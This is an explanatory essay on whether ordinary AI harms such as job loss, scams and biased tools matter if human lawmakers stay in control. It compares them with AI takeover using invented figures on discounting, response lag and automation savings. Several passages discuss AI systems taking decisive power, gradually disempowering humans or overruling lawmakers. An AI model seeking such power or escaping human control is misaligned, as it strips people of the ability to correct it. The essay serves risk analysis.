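# Catastrophic AI scenarios and ordinary AI harms: do the lesser problems matter if human lawmakers stay in control?

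## The two positions and the terms they use

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which ones deserve attention. Some worry above all that AI systems could one day take power from humans permanently. Others worry about what AI does to jobs, incomes, elections and public services while humans are still in charge. The dispute is largely about whether job loss, fraud or unfair automated decisions matter much if human lawmakers stay in control and can repair the harm afterwards.

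Suppose that within three years AI systems take over the work of half the office staff in a rich democracy, from bookkeepers and claims handlers to junior lawyers. Elections still go ahead on schedule, the courts sit, and parliament can pass any law it likes. Some forecasts from inside the industry are similar. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks AI could eliminate half of white-collar roles within five years and push unemployment up to 20%, according to Burleigh (2025), in *AI expert says it’s ‘not a question’ that AI will take over*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville whom she also quotes, expects unemployment of up to 99% over the same period.

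On one view, this is a minor problem compared with an AI takeover. The country in the example can produce at least as much as before, and probably more, since machines now do the work for less. The income no longer reaches the people who used to earn it, but a government can address that with taxes, benefits and public jobs. The people out of work can vote, and if the first law fails, parliament can pass another. Humans who have lost power to AI systems get no second attempt, so on this view even a very bad decade of unemployment is a less serious kind of problem.

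The other answer is that lawmakers may not repair the damage. Three years gives a legislature little time to recognise the problem, agree on a response and set up an office to distribute the money, and households miss mortgage payments in the meantime. A contributor to Boston Review describes the labour market as "the main mechanism we use to share out income in society". Losing half of a country's office jobs would damage that mechanism, and probably the tax base too. The hopeful answer also assumes that lawmakers will stay able and willing to act for people whose work the economy no longer needs.

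### Terms

An *ordinary harm* is damage from AI that leaves humans in charge of government and the economy. Examples include job loss, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and unfair automated decisions. Ordinary harms can be any size. A terrorist attack that AI helped to plan would count even if it killed thousands of people, provided governments survived.

A *takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell made a similar distinction in a passage quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

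An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It differs from a takeover, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) fears that an uncontrolled leap in AI abilities would end in "oligarchy or extinction". A permanent oligarchy would be an existential catastrophe in which a few humans held power. The post also presents Plan A, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out the best course it can imagine for the United States up to 2040. Around that year, after long work to make sure that AI systems share human aims, humans give them the final say over nuclear weapons but continue to run day-to-day policy themselves. This comes close to the definition of a takeover, but the group counts it as a success.

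Other writers sort the risks by cause. *Alignment is not all you need* lists malfunctions, misuse and loss of control. This helps engineers but doesn't separate catastrophic harms from ordinary ones, because a malfunction can be a biased hiring tool or a fatal error in military decision-making.

Humans have *formal control* when they hold the offices and the legal power to decide, and *effective control* when they can in practice notice a problem, agree on a remedy and enforce it. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht recalls the hearings in which some members of the US Congress could not grasp the technology or the business model of social media companies. Congress had all the legal power it needed over those firms, but some of its members lacked the understanding needed to notice a problem and choose a remedy. The hopeful answer requires both kinds of control, but the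 description of the invented country above stipulates only formal control.

*Response lag* is the time from the start of a harm to a working remedy. It has three parts:

$$L = T_{\text{recognition}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{implementation}}$$

To use made-up numbers, if statisticians need nine months to tell AI layoffs from a normal slump, parliament needs eighteen months to pass a law, and a new agency needs twelve months to start paying, the total lag is 39 months. The office jobs in the example disappeared within 36 months. An existing programme, such as unemployment insurance, has a much shorter lag because the law and the payment office are in place before the layoffs begin.

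### How ordinary harms differ

Ordinary harms differ enough that a claim true of one can be false of another. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions several real cases. One is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The developers had trained it on data that included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a useful warning has to come before the prescription. A hospital can switch off such a tool in an afternoon, but it cannot go back and treat the patients whose sepsis the tool missed. "Reversible" can therefore mean that the cause can be stopped or that the loss can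 be repaired, and a harm may be reversible in only one of these senses.

The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, was far larger and quicker. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part in it. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too steeply. They work about as fast as the harm because they stop trading automatically.

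Narayanan and Kapoor also note substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. These losses affect few occupations and come more slowly than a market crash. They are also hard to reverse, because thousands of clients have each found a cheaper way to get text written and there is no single system to shut down. If a convincing deepfake appeared on the eve of an election, a court could order its removal within days, but that would not give voters back the choice they would have made without it.

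The mass loss of office jobs is the hard case for both sides because it is as broad as an economic crash, cannot be switched off, and moves faster than most legislation.

### Four positions

The two answers to the opening case are too coarse for the actual debate, in which people hold at least four positions.

People who give preventing AI takeover priority over everything else tend to argue that ordinary harms matter little because human institutions can stop or repair them. This can be called the *correctability argument*. It is usually made in passing, and often only in part. The fullest version among recent statements is Alexander's, from July 2026. In the Plan A scenario, AI systems become able to do most white-collar jobs in the 2030s, and he covers the consequences in a few lines. "The electorate solves this with a 'citizen's dividend'", he writes, which is "very easy to afford" because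 AI has pushed yearly economic growth into double and even triple digits. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Most of the rest of the post is about keeping AI under control. Alexander's confidence in voters applies to a world that has already slowed AI down, however. The scenario assumes by design that America makes only good choices, and he doubts that even "a nimble and competent government" could keep up with an uncontrolled leap in AI abilities.

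Other sources contain only half of the position. An AI safety FAQ, *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, calls unemployment "a real concern" but "not the kind of life-and-death risk for humanity that we focus on". It ranks the problems but does not claim that governments will fix the lesser one. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog about US law, contains the other half. It urges readers to trust institutions, including the press, universities and civil society, "to detect and remedy problems as they occur", and then tells them to relax. It does not rank those problems against a takeover. Burleigh reports that Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in 2023 that AI would bring "universal high income". Musk treated job loss as harmless because goods would be plentiful, and he gave lawmakers no particular role in fixing it.

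Narayanan and Kapoor also trust institutions, but for a different reason. They think AI will take decades to change the economy, because firms, professions and governments adopt new tools slowly, and that institutions will adapt along the way. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. They expect the same dangers that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies, including inequality. They say "we can and must regulate" AI when it enters a new field with high stakes. But they think drastic measures against a takeover would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

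In July 2025, a Brookings commentary similarly advised policymakers and researchers to give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent AI risks. It gave existential risk lower priority without dismissing it, arguing that systems capable of threatening humanity were not close. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, shares the long-run optimism but trusts markets more than regulators. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in May, he said capitalist society "is very good at recreating jobs", though he allowed that a town that loses its factory may not be better off.

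Both camps trust human institutions to cope with job loss, which makes them easy to confuse, but they draw opposite conclusions from that trust. Alexander argues that voters could deal with unemployment, so scarce effort should go into preventing an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions have time and that a sudden takeover is implausible, so policy should focus on problems such as inequality and unsafe products.

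They also disagree about the order of events. Brookings expects ordinary harms now and existential ones perhaps much later. Holden Karnofsky argues in his blog post *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI* that it is "too quick to think of technological unemployment as the next problem" and to place the stranger dangers much further off. AI may not outcompete low-skilled workers decades before it outcompetes everyone else, so mass unemployment might arrive with the far larger changes or after them, leaving no chance to deal with unemployment first.

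The third position is the *speed objection*, that AI may do lasting damage before institutions can act. Amodei is its best-known holder. In remarks reported by Fortune, he said that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and warned that a system under unusual strain can produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption". In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that governments' first steps on AI were "at least a year out of step" with its progress, a rough estimate of the response lag so far. Anthropic announced a policy framework for job displacement alongside the essay. Amodei is no less worried about the larger dangers. His essay from that January, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers five groups of risk, which by Quartz's summary include AI autonomy and misuse by states as well as economic disruption. Quartz also remarked that the warning doubled as a positioning statement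 for his company. People who don't sell AI products have voiced the same fear. *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist in September 2025, called countries "complacent or politically paralysed" facing a massive and perhaps permanent disruption to the job market.

The *erosion objection* is that AI may weaken the institutions meant to correct its harms. Giving those institutions more time would not be enough to answer it. In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher asks readers to imagine that AI is safe and does what its users want, so there is no takeover by rogue machines, but companies and governments automate themselves. He asks how people will influence these institutions "when we are no longer the force powering them". Fisher considers new laws necessary but not sufficient, because an executive branch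 with superintelligent AI would be too strong for legislatures and courts that oversee it by the old methods. A LessWrong post, *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, blurs the line between ordinary harm and takeover. It ends by suggesting that AIs might "win out in a trillion small familiar ways" instead of in one crushing step, an idea close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment.

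Leicht makes both the speed and erosion objections. He thinks slow-moving governments will struggle to keep up with AI, and that mass white-collar job losses could push politics towards unsustainable social programmes or crackdowns on the technology. He expects this turmoil in the years between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability in nearly every field. In those years, governments would also have to decide whether to allow superintelligence, and on what terms. If he is right, someone who cares only about preventing a takeover still has a reason to care about office workers, because the parliament disrupted by their job losses will also decide on superintelligence.

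## Why correctable harms are said to matter less

The correctability argument starts from the thought that a loss someone can repair is less serious than a loss nobody can. In full, it has five premises:

1. The badness of a harm depends on its size and on how long it lasts.
2. A takeover is permanent.
3. An ordinary harm lasts only until someone corrects it.
4. Humans who are still in control will notice the harm, want to correct it and be able to.
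5. The wealth that AI creates will make correction cheaper.

If all five premises hold, even a very large ordinary harm should be less bad than a takeover. The premises aren't enough to support the further conclusions some people draw, that ordinary harms matter little or that nobody needs to work on them yet.

### Permanence

The first three premises come from philosophical work on existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom graded risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. He called a harm *endurable* if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and *terminal* if it kills them or leaves them permanently unable to live anything like the life they want. In his grid, a stolen car and a national recession are endurable, while a fatal car crash and a genocide are terminal. An existential risk is terminal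 for humanity as a whole. Bostrom counted even major global recessions as endurable, so mass unemployment from AI would also be endurable, provided it ended.

The distinction matters in practice because societies usually manage danger by trial and error. They learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and chemical leaks by suffering some and then changing their habits and rules. Bostrom pointed out that this method fails for a disaster that leaves nobody in a position to learn from it. Someone has to foresee such a disaster and act to prevent it before any example has occurred. Foresight is scarce, so according to the correctability argument, people should use it to prevent an AI takeover and handle ordinary harms in the usual way, through reform after the damage occurs.

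In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord notes that existential risks "allow no second chances". He describes three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, he asked why later generations should need help, given that they will probably be richer and better able to look after themselves. He answered that they cannot undo an irrevocable loss. It may seem to follow that present people can leave more of the work to later people when a loss can be repaired. The correctability argument applies this reasoning to the next few years rather than centuries.

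Premise 2 is true by definition, since a takeover is an outcome that humans cannot reverse. But the correctability argument also depends on a takeover being very bad, and a permanent outcome need not be. In the Plan A scenario, humans hand AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and go on living well. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a much worse case, in which a superintelligence keeps the human species alive much as people have kept giant pandas, in a future worth almost nothing.

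The same paper also raises a problem for premise 3, because changes far milder than extinction can become permanent too. In one of its examples, new biological weapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% worse at every later date. The paper splits the effect of any such action into two parts:

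$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

$P_b$ is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe without the action, and $P_x$ is the probability with it. $K_b$ and $K_x$ are the corresponding expected values of the future if humanity avoids one. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the sum is (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4, so the world government leaves humanity worse off in expectation even though it eliminates the existential risk.

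An ordinary harm from AI could have the same structure. Suppose job losses concentrated wealth and political power in a few hands, and this distribution became permanent. The future might be 5% or 10% worse for ever, even though humans had stayed in charge throughout. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas) as a likely time for distributions of power to become permanent in this way.

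Bostrom suggested a reply, quoted in the paper, that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, so the differences between them would fade. This applies the correctability argument to whole civilisations, which would eventually fix their mistakes if they survived. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep his present aims. The case is extreme, but it shows that self-correction depends on who holds power and what they want, which is the subject of premise 4.

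Philosophers also dispute what counts as an existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or of expected value. A decade of political breakdown might leave a good future possible but much less likely. That would be a large loss of expected value, even though the potential had arguably survived.

### An illustration with numbers

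The figures in this example are invented. They show how the ranking of two risks can depend on which years count and how much.

A *welfare-year* is everything good in everyone's lives over one year, at today's level. Suppose a takeover has a 1% chance of destroying all welfare forever, and an ordinary harm has a 50% chance of removing 10% of welfare for ten years, after which lawmakers correct it. The expected loss from each, in welfare-years, is its probability times its size times its duration.

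| Years that count | Expected loss from takeover | Expected loss from ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|
| The next 100, all equally | 1 | 0.5 |
| The next 10,000, all equally | 100 | 0.5 |
| All future years, with a 3% yearly discount | about 0.33 | about 0.43 |

The loss from the ordinary harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 welfare-years over any period longer than a decade. The loss from the takeover is 0.01 welfare-years for every year counted. The two losses are equal at 50 years, and over 10,000 years the loss from the takeover is 200 times larger.

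Discounting reverses the order because it shrinks the distant future. With continuous discounting at 3%, a loss $t$ years from now has a weight of $e^{-0.03t}$, so a loss in a hundred years counts for about 5% of the same loss today. All future years together then add up to only 1/0.03, or 33.3, present years:

$$0.01 \int_0^\infty e^{-0.03t}\,dt \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad 0.05 \int_0^{10} e^{-0.03t}\,dt \approx 0.43$$

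The first ten years make up 8.6 of the 33.3. The ordinary harm falls entirely within those years, while most of the takeover's damage comes later, when discounting leaves it little weight. With these figures, the ranking of the two harms reverses at a discount rate of about 2.2%.

Whether anyone should discount welfare at such a rate is a moral question. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that most of the discount rate economists use reflects the fact that money is more useful if you have it earlier, and he accepts that reason for discounting. But the example counts welfare, not money, so it needs pure time preference, the view that a good matters less simply because it comes later. Ord thinks this view has absurd results. An older brother's life would matter more than his younger brother's, even if both lives were equally long and happy. At a rate of 1%, an event 10,000 years from now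 would matter about 22,000 times as much as the same event 11,000 years from now, though hardly anyone has such a preference between dates that distant.

A better reason to discount future welfare is that humanity may not survive to enjoy it. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. If that risk continued at a constant rate, it would justify a discount of about 0.18% a year. The expected losses would then be about 5.5 welfare-years for the takeover and 0.5 for the ordinary harm. This discount greatly narrows the gap, but the takeover's expected loss is still larger. Someone who accepts the other figures and still puts the ordinary harm first must care less about later people, or care mainly about the next few decades.

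### Smaller than a takeover, but not small

A loss of half a welfare-year per person is 200 times smaller than the loss of 100 from a takeover, but it can still be one of the worst things that ever happened. In a world of eight billion people, it is equivalent to everyone losing six months of everything good in their lives.

Bostrom wrote that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable, and his examples of endurable disasters include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Yet he also described the worst catastrophes so far as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Readers who remember only that phrase can easily mistake smaller harms for minor ones. Ord sets lesser disasters aside in his book because they fall outside its topic, but he adds that they would be terrible.

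The good that extra work on a problem would do depends on how much the work would reduce the problem, as well as on the problem's size. Bostrom also allowed for this, considering a risk more serious, other things equal, if human action could change its probability significantly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government has one budget to spend. It could lower the chance of a takeover from 1% to 0.999%, or shorten the ordinary harm from ten years to nine. Shortening the harm would save 0.05 welfare-years. Lowering the takeover risk would save 0.001 welfare-years over a century, a fiftieth as much, but 0.1 over 10,000 years, twice as much. If nobody knew how to lower the takeover risk at all, the money should go to the ordinary harm however long the future was.

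People who put takeover first often answer that extra effort achieves more where few people are working. Bostrom was surprised in 2002 by how little systematic work existed on existential risks, and noted that markets tend to undersupply protection that benefits the whole world. Ord made a similar point about neglect in 2020. The argument is reasonable, but it needs current evidence about who is working on what, because neglect can change within a few years. The size of each harm also doesn't show how neglected it is.

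### People whom later correction does not help

Premise 3 treats society as a single patient who falls ill and then recovers, which leaves out the people who die before the recovery. Ord discusses the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe. Civilisation did not collapse, and Ord thinks a one-page history of humanity probably wouldn't mention the plague.

Bostrom acknowledges that a harm humanity can endure may be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. Job loss rarely kills, but it can do damage that a later law won't undo. Imagine a translator who loses her clients at 55 and her house at 57, and whose country introduces a generous basic income when she is 60. The income helps her from then on, but it doesn't make up for the previous five years, because everyone receives the same amount, including neighbours who lost nothing.

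If a fifth of the loss in the earlier example continued for another thirty years because some victims never recovered, the expected loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 welfare-years. That is not far below the takeover's expected loss of 1 over a century.

A defender of the correctability argument can reply that a takeover would leave far more victims uncompensated, probably including everyone who lost out in the earlier disruption. That is a good reason to consider a takeover worse, but it doesn't show that the translator's loss is minor, or that a payment at 60 is as good as one at 55.

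### Noticing, wanting and being able

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which requires that people notice a harm, want to act on it, and are able to. Different harms put different conditions in doubt. An applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects sees only her own rejection, so the bias is hard to notice. Everyone can see that translators are losing work, but their former clients like the lower prices, so people may not want to act. A mass loss of office jobs would be visible and unpopular, but the state might not be able to act in time and pay for a remedy.

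Small doubts about each condition add up. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the probability that all three hold is about 73%. Suppose the harm from the earlier example continues for the rest of the century in the other 27% of cases. It then lasts 34 years on average instead of ten, and the expected loss is 1.7 welfare-years, compared with 1 for the takeover. If the harm continued for 10,000 years in those cases, the expected loss would be about 136 welfare-years, compared with 100 for the takeover.

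These calculations probably exaggerate the danger. The conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a state with good labour statistics tends to have working benefit offices too. Governments can also try again many times, and a partial remedy is better than none. But the calculations may understate the danger in one way, because they keep the harm the same size while people wait, and a real harm might grow. Even so, the correctability argument can't rest on permanence alone. It needs evidence that correction is very likely, because a modest chance of lasting failure can outweigh a small chance of takeover.

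### A basic income after the shock

The fullest defence of premise 5, about wealth, comes from online forums about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Some participants argue that governments can wait until AI has taken people's jobs to introduce it, because it would be easier to pass then.

Before AI replaced a third of office workers, lawmakers would have to find money for a problem that many doubt will arrive. Afterwards, the problem would be obvious, and there would be money to deal with it, because AI that can do so much work should also make the economy grow unusually fast. People who expect automation on this scale often expect growth of 10% to 30% a year. Governments sent out money at short notice during the covid-19 pandemic, despite a recession, and should find it easier to respond to an emergency during a boom.

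The usual objections to a basic income are that it costs too much, goes to people who don't need it and discourages work. These objections would also be weaker, because a booming economy could afford the payments and there would be less reason to worry about discouraging work that machines were doing. If paperwork held up the payments, AI could help with it. One person who makes this argument doesn't expect the remedy to be needed, and puts the probability of the shock below 1 in 10,000.

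Growth would still take time to pay for the basic income. If the displaced workers used to earn a fifth of national income and the state collects 30% of any extra output, the extra revenue would match their old earnings after a little over five years at 10% growth, or about two years at 30%. Both figures depend on existing tax revenue holding up, which is doubtful if the state relies on taxing wages that are disappearing. A basic income that replaces wages costs far more than one that only tops them up. The forum argument also depends on people keeping their political influence after they lose their jobs.

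### The surplus objection

Another objection is that when an AI system first becomes cheaper than a worker, the saving is too small to compensate the worker. Most of the system's price goes on chips, data centres and electricity. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $60,000 a year and an AI system does the same work for $59,000. If the insurer switches, the handler loses $60,000 a year, but the insurer saves only $1,000. Even a tax that took the entire saving would replace less than 2% of the lost salary.

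Now suppose the price of the AI system falls by 20% a year and the government promises each former worker $30,000. The table shows how much of that payment the saving on one job would cover.

| Year | Cost of the AI system | Saving compared with the worker | Balance after paying $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $59,000 | $1,000 | −$29,000 |
| 2 | $47,200 | $12,800 | −$17,200 |
| 3 | $37,760 | $22,240 | −$7,760 |
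| 4 | $30,208 | $29,792 | −$208 |
| 5 | $24,166 | $35,834 | +$5,834 |

The danger lies in the four years when the saving is too small to support the person who lost the job. After that, the saving is more than enough.

The government could borrow to cover the shortfalls, which add up to about $54,000 per worker. If the AI system kept getting cheaper at the same rate, the government could repay the loan in the ninth year, even at 4% interest. But lenders would have to believe that the price will keep falling and that future governments will tax the gains. The figures in the table also depend on the state collecting the whole saving. Competition might instead force insurers to pass it on to customers as lower premiums, which would let $30,000 buy more but leave less to tax.

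Another reply is that the government can raise money from other taxes, such as those on profits, land and wealth. The country still produces as much as before, so the problem is how to share it out. This is mostly right, but countries often tax income from capital more lightly than wages, so revenue would fall as income moved from workers to owners, unless lawmakers rewrote the tax code. Also, in the first year, nearly all of the insurer's former wage bill pays for electricity, machinery and buildings that other people might have used. Higher taxes can redistribute income, but they don't create those resources.

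Industries that automate early could also support workers in industries that automate later, but the figures in the table suggest that this help would be limited. If insurers switched four years before law firms, each former insurance job would leave a surplus of $5,834 in year five after supporting the person who used to do it. A lawyer who had just lost her job would need $29,000 beyond the saving on her own post, so supporting her would take the surplus from about five insurance jobs. If many industries automated at once, there would be no early surplus to share.

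Some economically minded critics reject the starting point. They expect wages to fall a little when AI becomes slightly cheaper, which would keep many people in work, and they point out that building data centres takes a lot of labour. Workers also differ in skill, so AI would replace the least productive first. By the time it had replaced most workers, it would be much cheaper than the average person it had displaced. On this account, job losses and the surplus would grow together, narrowing the gap.

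The forum argument and the surplus objection describe different stages of the same process. Growth of 30% a year is hard to imagine while AI is barely cheaper than a person, so the windfall and Alexander's citizen's dividend belong to the later years of the table. Premise 5 is plausible for those years. In the early years, people may lose their jobs before AI makes their country much richer, and the government would have to borrow or tax something else to support them.

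### Leaving the repair to a superintelligence

Some people who put takeover first go further and argue that an *aligned* superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the aims people intend, would end ordinary harms. It wouldn't discriminate against job applicants or wreck markets, and it would set up ways to deal with any bad side effects of its work. Work on alignment would therefore help with both kinds of problem, whereas fixing a biased hiring tool does nothing to prevent a takeover.

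Part of this claim is true by definition. If "aligned" means good for humanity as a whole, an aligned superintelligence will treat people well, and the difficulty is getting anyone to build it. But developers could also align a system with its owner's wishes, and the owner of a firm that has replaced its staff may want to keep the proceeds. Making AI obey the law would help only partly. A system that obeys property law would presumably obey a law on unemployment benefits too, but legislators would have to pass that law first.

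The claim also assumes that the superintelligence arrives in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people would face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. In a newsletter post about the paper, under the same title, Forethought accepts that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the resulting problems but expects others to arise before it exists. Forethought also expects there to be too little time for "slow trial and error", which is how societies have usually dealt with endurable harms.

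Lawmakers might ignore the superintelligence if it could only advise them, and the earlier doubts about whether they want to act would remain. But if it could overrule them, humans would no longer have the control that premise 4 depends on. A society might willingly accept this, but it could no longer claim that ordinary harms are safe because human lawmakers can fix them.

Forethought adds that some remedies are feasible only in advance, such as an agreement to share power after artificial general intelligence arrives. Each company or country has some reason to accept a guaranteed share as long as nobody knows which will come out ahead, but the winner would have much less reason to sign afterward.

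## Models of harm that grows faster than the response

In the welfare-year comparison, the ordinary harm stayed the same size until lawmakers ended it. People who hold the speed objection can accept that humans stay in office, want to act and know of a remedy that works. They claim that the harm will multiply during the response lag, and that the remedy won't undo all the damage done before it arrives. The first claim depends on how many times the harm doubles before the remedy takes effect.

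### A lag model

This model is only an illustration. Suppose a harm starts at a size of $h_0$ per month and doubles every $d$ months. After a response lag of $L$ months, a remedy stops it completely. The size of the harm at that moment, and the total suffered by then, are:

$$h(L) = h_0\,2^{L/d} \qquad\qquad H(L) = h_0\,\frac{d}{\ln 2}\left(2^{L/d}-1\right)$$

The second formula adds up the harm over the months of waiting. In a hypothetical example, AI-written scams cost a country's residents $10 million a month at the start.

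| Doubling time | Response lag | Monthly loss when the remedy arrives | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months | 24 months | $18 million (1.8 times the start) | $328 million |
| 4 months | 24 months | $640 million (64 times) | $3.6 billion |
| 4 months | 3 months | $17 million (1.7 times) | $39 million |

If the scams had stayed at $10 million a month, residents would have lost $240 million in two years. Monthly losses that double every 28 months raise that total by about a third, which a country can tolerate, but losses that double every four months raise it to 15 times the $240 million.

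The 1.8-fold and 1.7-fold results are close because the harm has time for less than one doubling in both cases. A government that can't slow the scams down can therefore get a similar result by responding faster. Three months is far too short to pass a new law, but it may be long enough for an existing programme to pay people, or for a bank regulator to use powers it already has. Even a modest gain in speed helps when a harm doubles quickly. If the harm doubles every four months, just over half of the two-year loss falls in the last four months, so a remedy that came four months sooner would prevent about half of the loss. It would prevent only about a fifth if the harm doubled every 28 months.

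### Which doubling time a harm follows

The 28-month doubling time resembles recent growth in firms' use of AI, and the 4-month one resembles recent growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Neither trend measures harm, so the result depends on which trend a given harm follows.

Job losses at an insurer should mostly grow with its use of AI. A system that can handle claims displaces nobody until the insurer has bought it, connected it to its records and satisfied its auditors. Fraud probably tracks AI capability more closely, since scammers can switch to a better model on the day it comes out without needing approval. Even so, fraud losses won't necessarily double when AI systems can do tasks twice as long.

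Many harms will depend on both the number of users and the AI's capability. Suppose total harm is the number of users times the damage each one does. If damage per user grows in proportion to capability, the harm after 24 months is 1.8 × 64, or about 115 times its starting size. If damage per user grows only with the square root of capability, the harm is 1.8 × 8, or about 14 times its starting size. Reasonable people can therefore start from the same two growth rates and reach very different forecasts, depending on how they think damage per user grows with capability.

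Past growth in use may also be a poor guide to future growth. If a claims handler costs $60,000 a year, an insurer saves money by replacing her with an AI system only when the system costs less than that. If the system's annual cost fell from $61,000 to $59,000, every insurer in the same position would start to save money by switching. Many of them could switch within a few months of each other, after years in which adoption barely grew.

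Growth in capability can also mislead by overstating the effect on the real world. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, concentrated in work such as software and mathematics where answers are easy to check, from broad ones, which matter for the messier tasks that make up much of the economy. The economists think narrow capabilities could accelerate without much effect on the real world. A four-month doubling time on coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to when AI could run a claims department.

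### What the lag model leaves out

Exponential growth can't go on forever. Over the 39-month response lag in the first example, a harm that doubled every four months would grow about 860-fold, and few harms could grow that much. The use of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve instead, which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

Suppose AI has displaced 1% of office workers so far and will eventually displace 20%. If displacement follows an S-shaped curve with an early doubling time of about four months, it will reach around 15% after two years, compared with less than 2% if the doubling time is 28 months. The ceiling rules out the absurd numbers, but in the fast case more than three quarters of the eventual job losses still happen before the remedy arrives.

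The model also treats the response lag as fixed, but a harm that grows quickly is easier to notice. Suppose people notice the scams once the monthly loss has quadrupled, and lawmakers then need 16 months to pass a law and put it into effect. The fast scams quadruple in eight months, so the law still takes effect in month 24 and the total loss is still $3.6 billion. The slow ones take 56 months to quadruple, so the law takes effect in month 72, after $2 billion in losses. The fast scams now do less than twice as much damage as the slow ones, compared with 11 times as much when both had the same lag.

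If the alarm also cut those 16 months to four, the fast scams would cost only about $400 million, a fifth as much as the slow ones. This counts in favour of the correctability argument. A sudden, obvious harm may bring a quick response, while a slow one can do more damage because nobody treats it as urgent.

People sometimes react before a legislature does. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But residents can see a data centre and object to it at a planning meeting, while a rejected job applicant can't see a biased hiring tool or object to it in that way.

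Even when lawmakers notice a fast-growing harm early, their remedy may also be too small. In the example with the 16-month delay, they first see a loss of $40 million a month, but by the time their law takes effect, the loss has grown to $640 million a month. A compensation fund sized for the original loss would cover a sixteenth of the new one.

Finally, in the model, all damage ends on the day the remedy arrives. If a fifth of the money lost to scams led to lasting hardship, like the translator's, the losses in the original table would leave about $730 million of lasting damage with fast growth and a two-year lag, $66 million with slow growth, and $8 million with fast growth and a three-month lag.

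### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

If a late response is so damaging, lawmakers might try to act before a harm appears. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but can't predict what it will do to society. Once its effects are obvious, so many people and firms depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) applies this problem, called *Collingridge's dilemma*, to AI.

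Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* gives two older examples, both invented by Thomas Midgley Jr. He found that a lead additive stopped car engines from knocking, and created the chemical Freon, which became essential for refrigeration. The first caused lead poisoning and the second damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both, as the correctability argument implies they would, but banning leaded petrol did not cure the people it had already poisoned.

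Collingridge's dilemma affects all three parts of the response lag. Recognition takes longest when the technology is new. Decision and implementation take longer once it has spread, because more voters and companies would lose from a change. An insurer that has closed its claims department can't quickly reopen it when parliament changes the law. The response lag may therefore lengthen as the technology spreads, even though the growing harm makes people more eager to act. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the harm. The lag may lengthen more for automated office work, which many respectable businesses will depend on, than for scams, which few depend on.

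The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Some measures partly avoid this dilemma because they don't depend on a detailed forecast. Unemployment insurance, for example, covers translators and claims handlers under the same rules, so nobody has to predict which of them will lose their jobs first.

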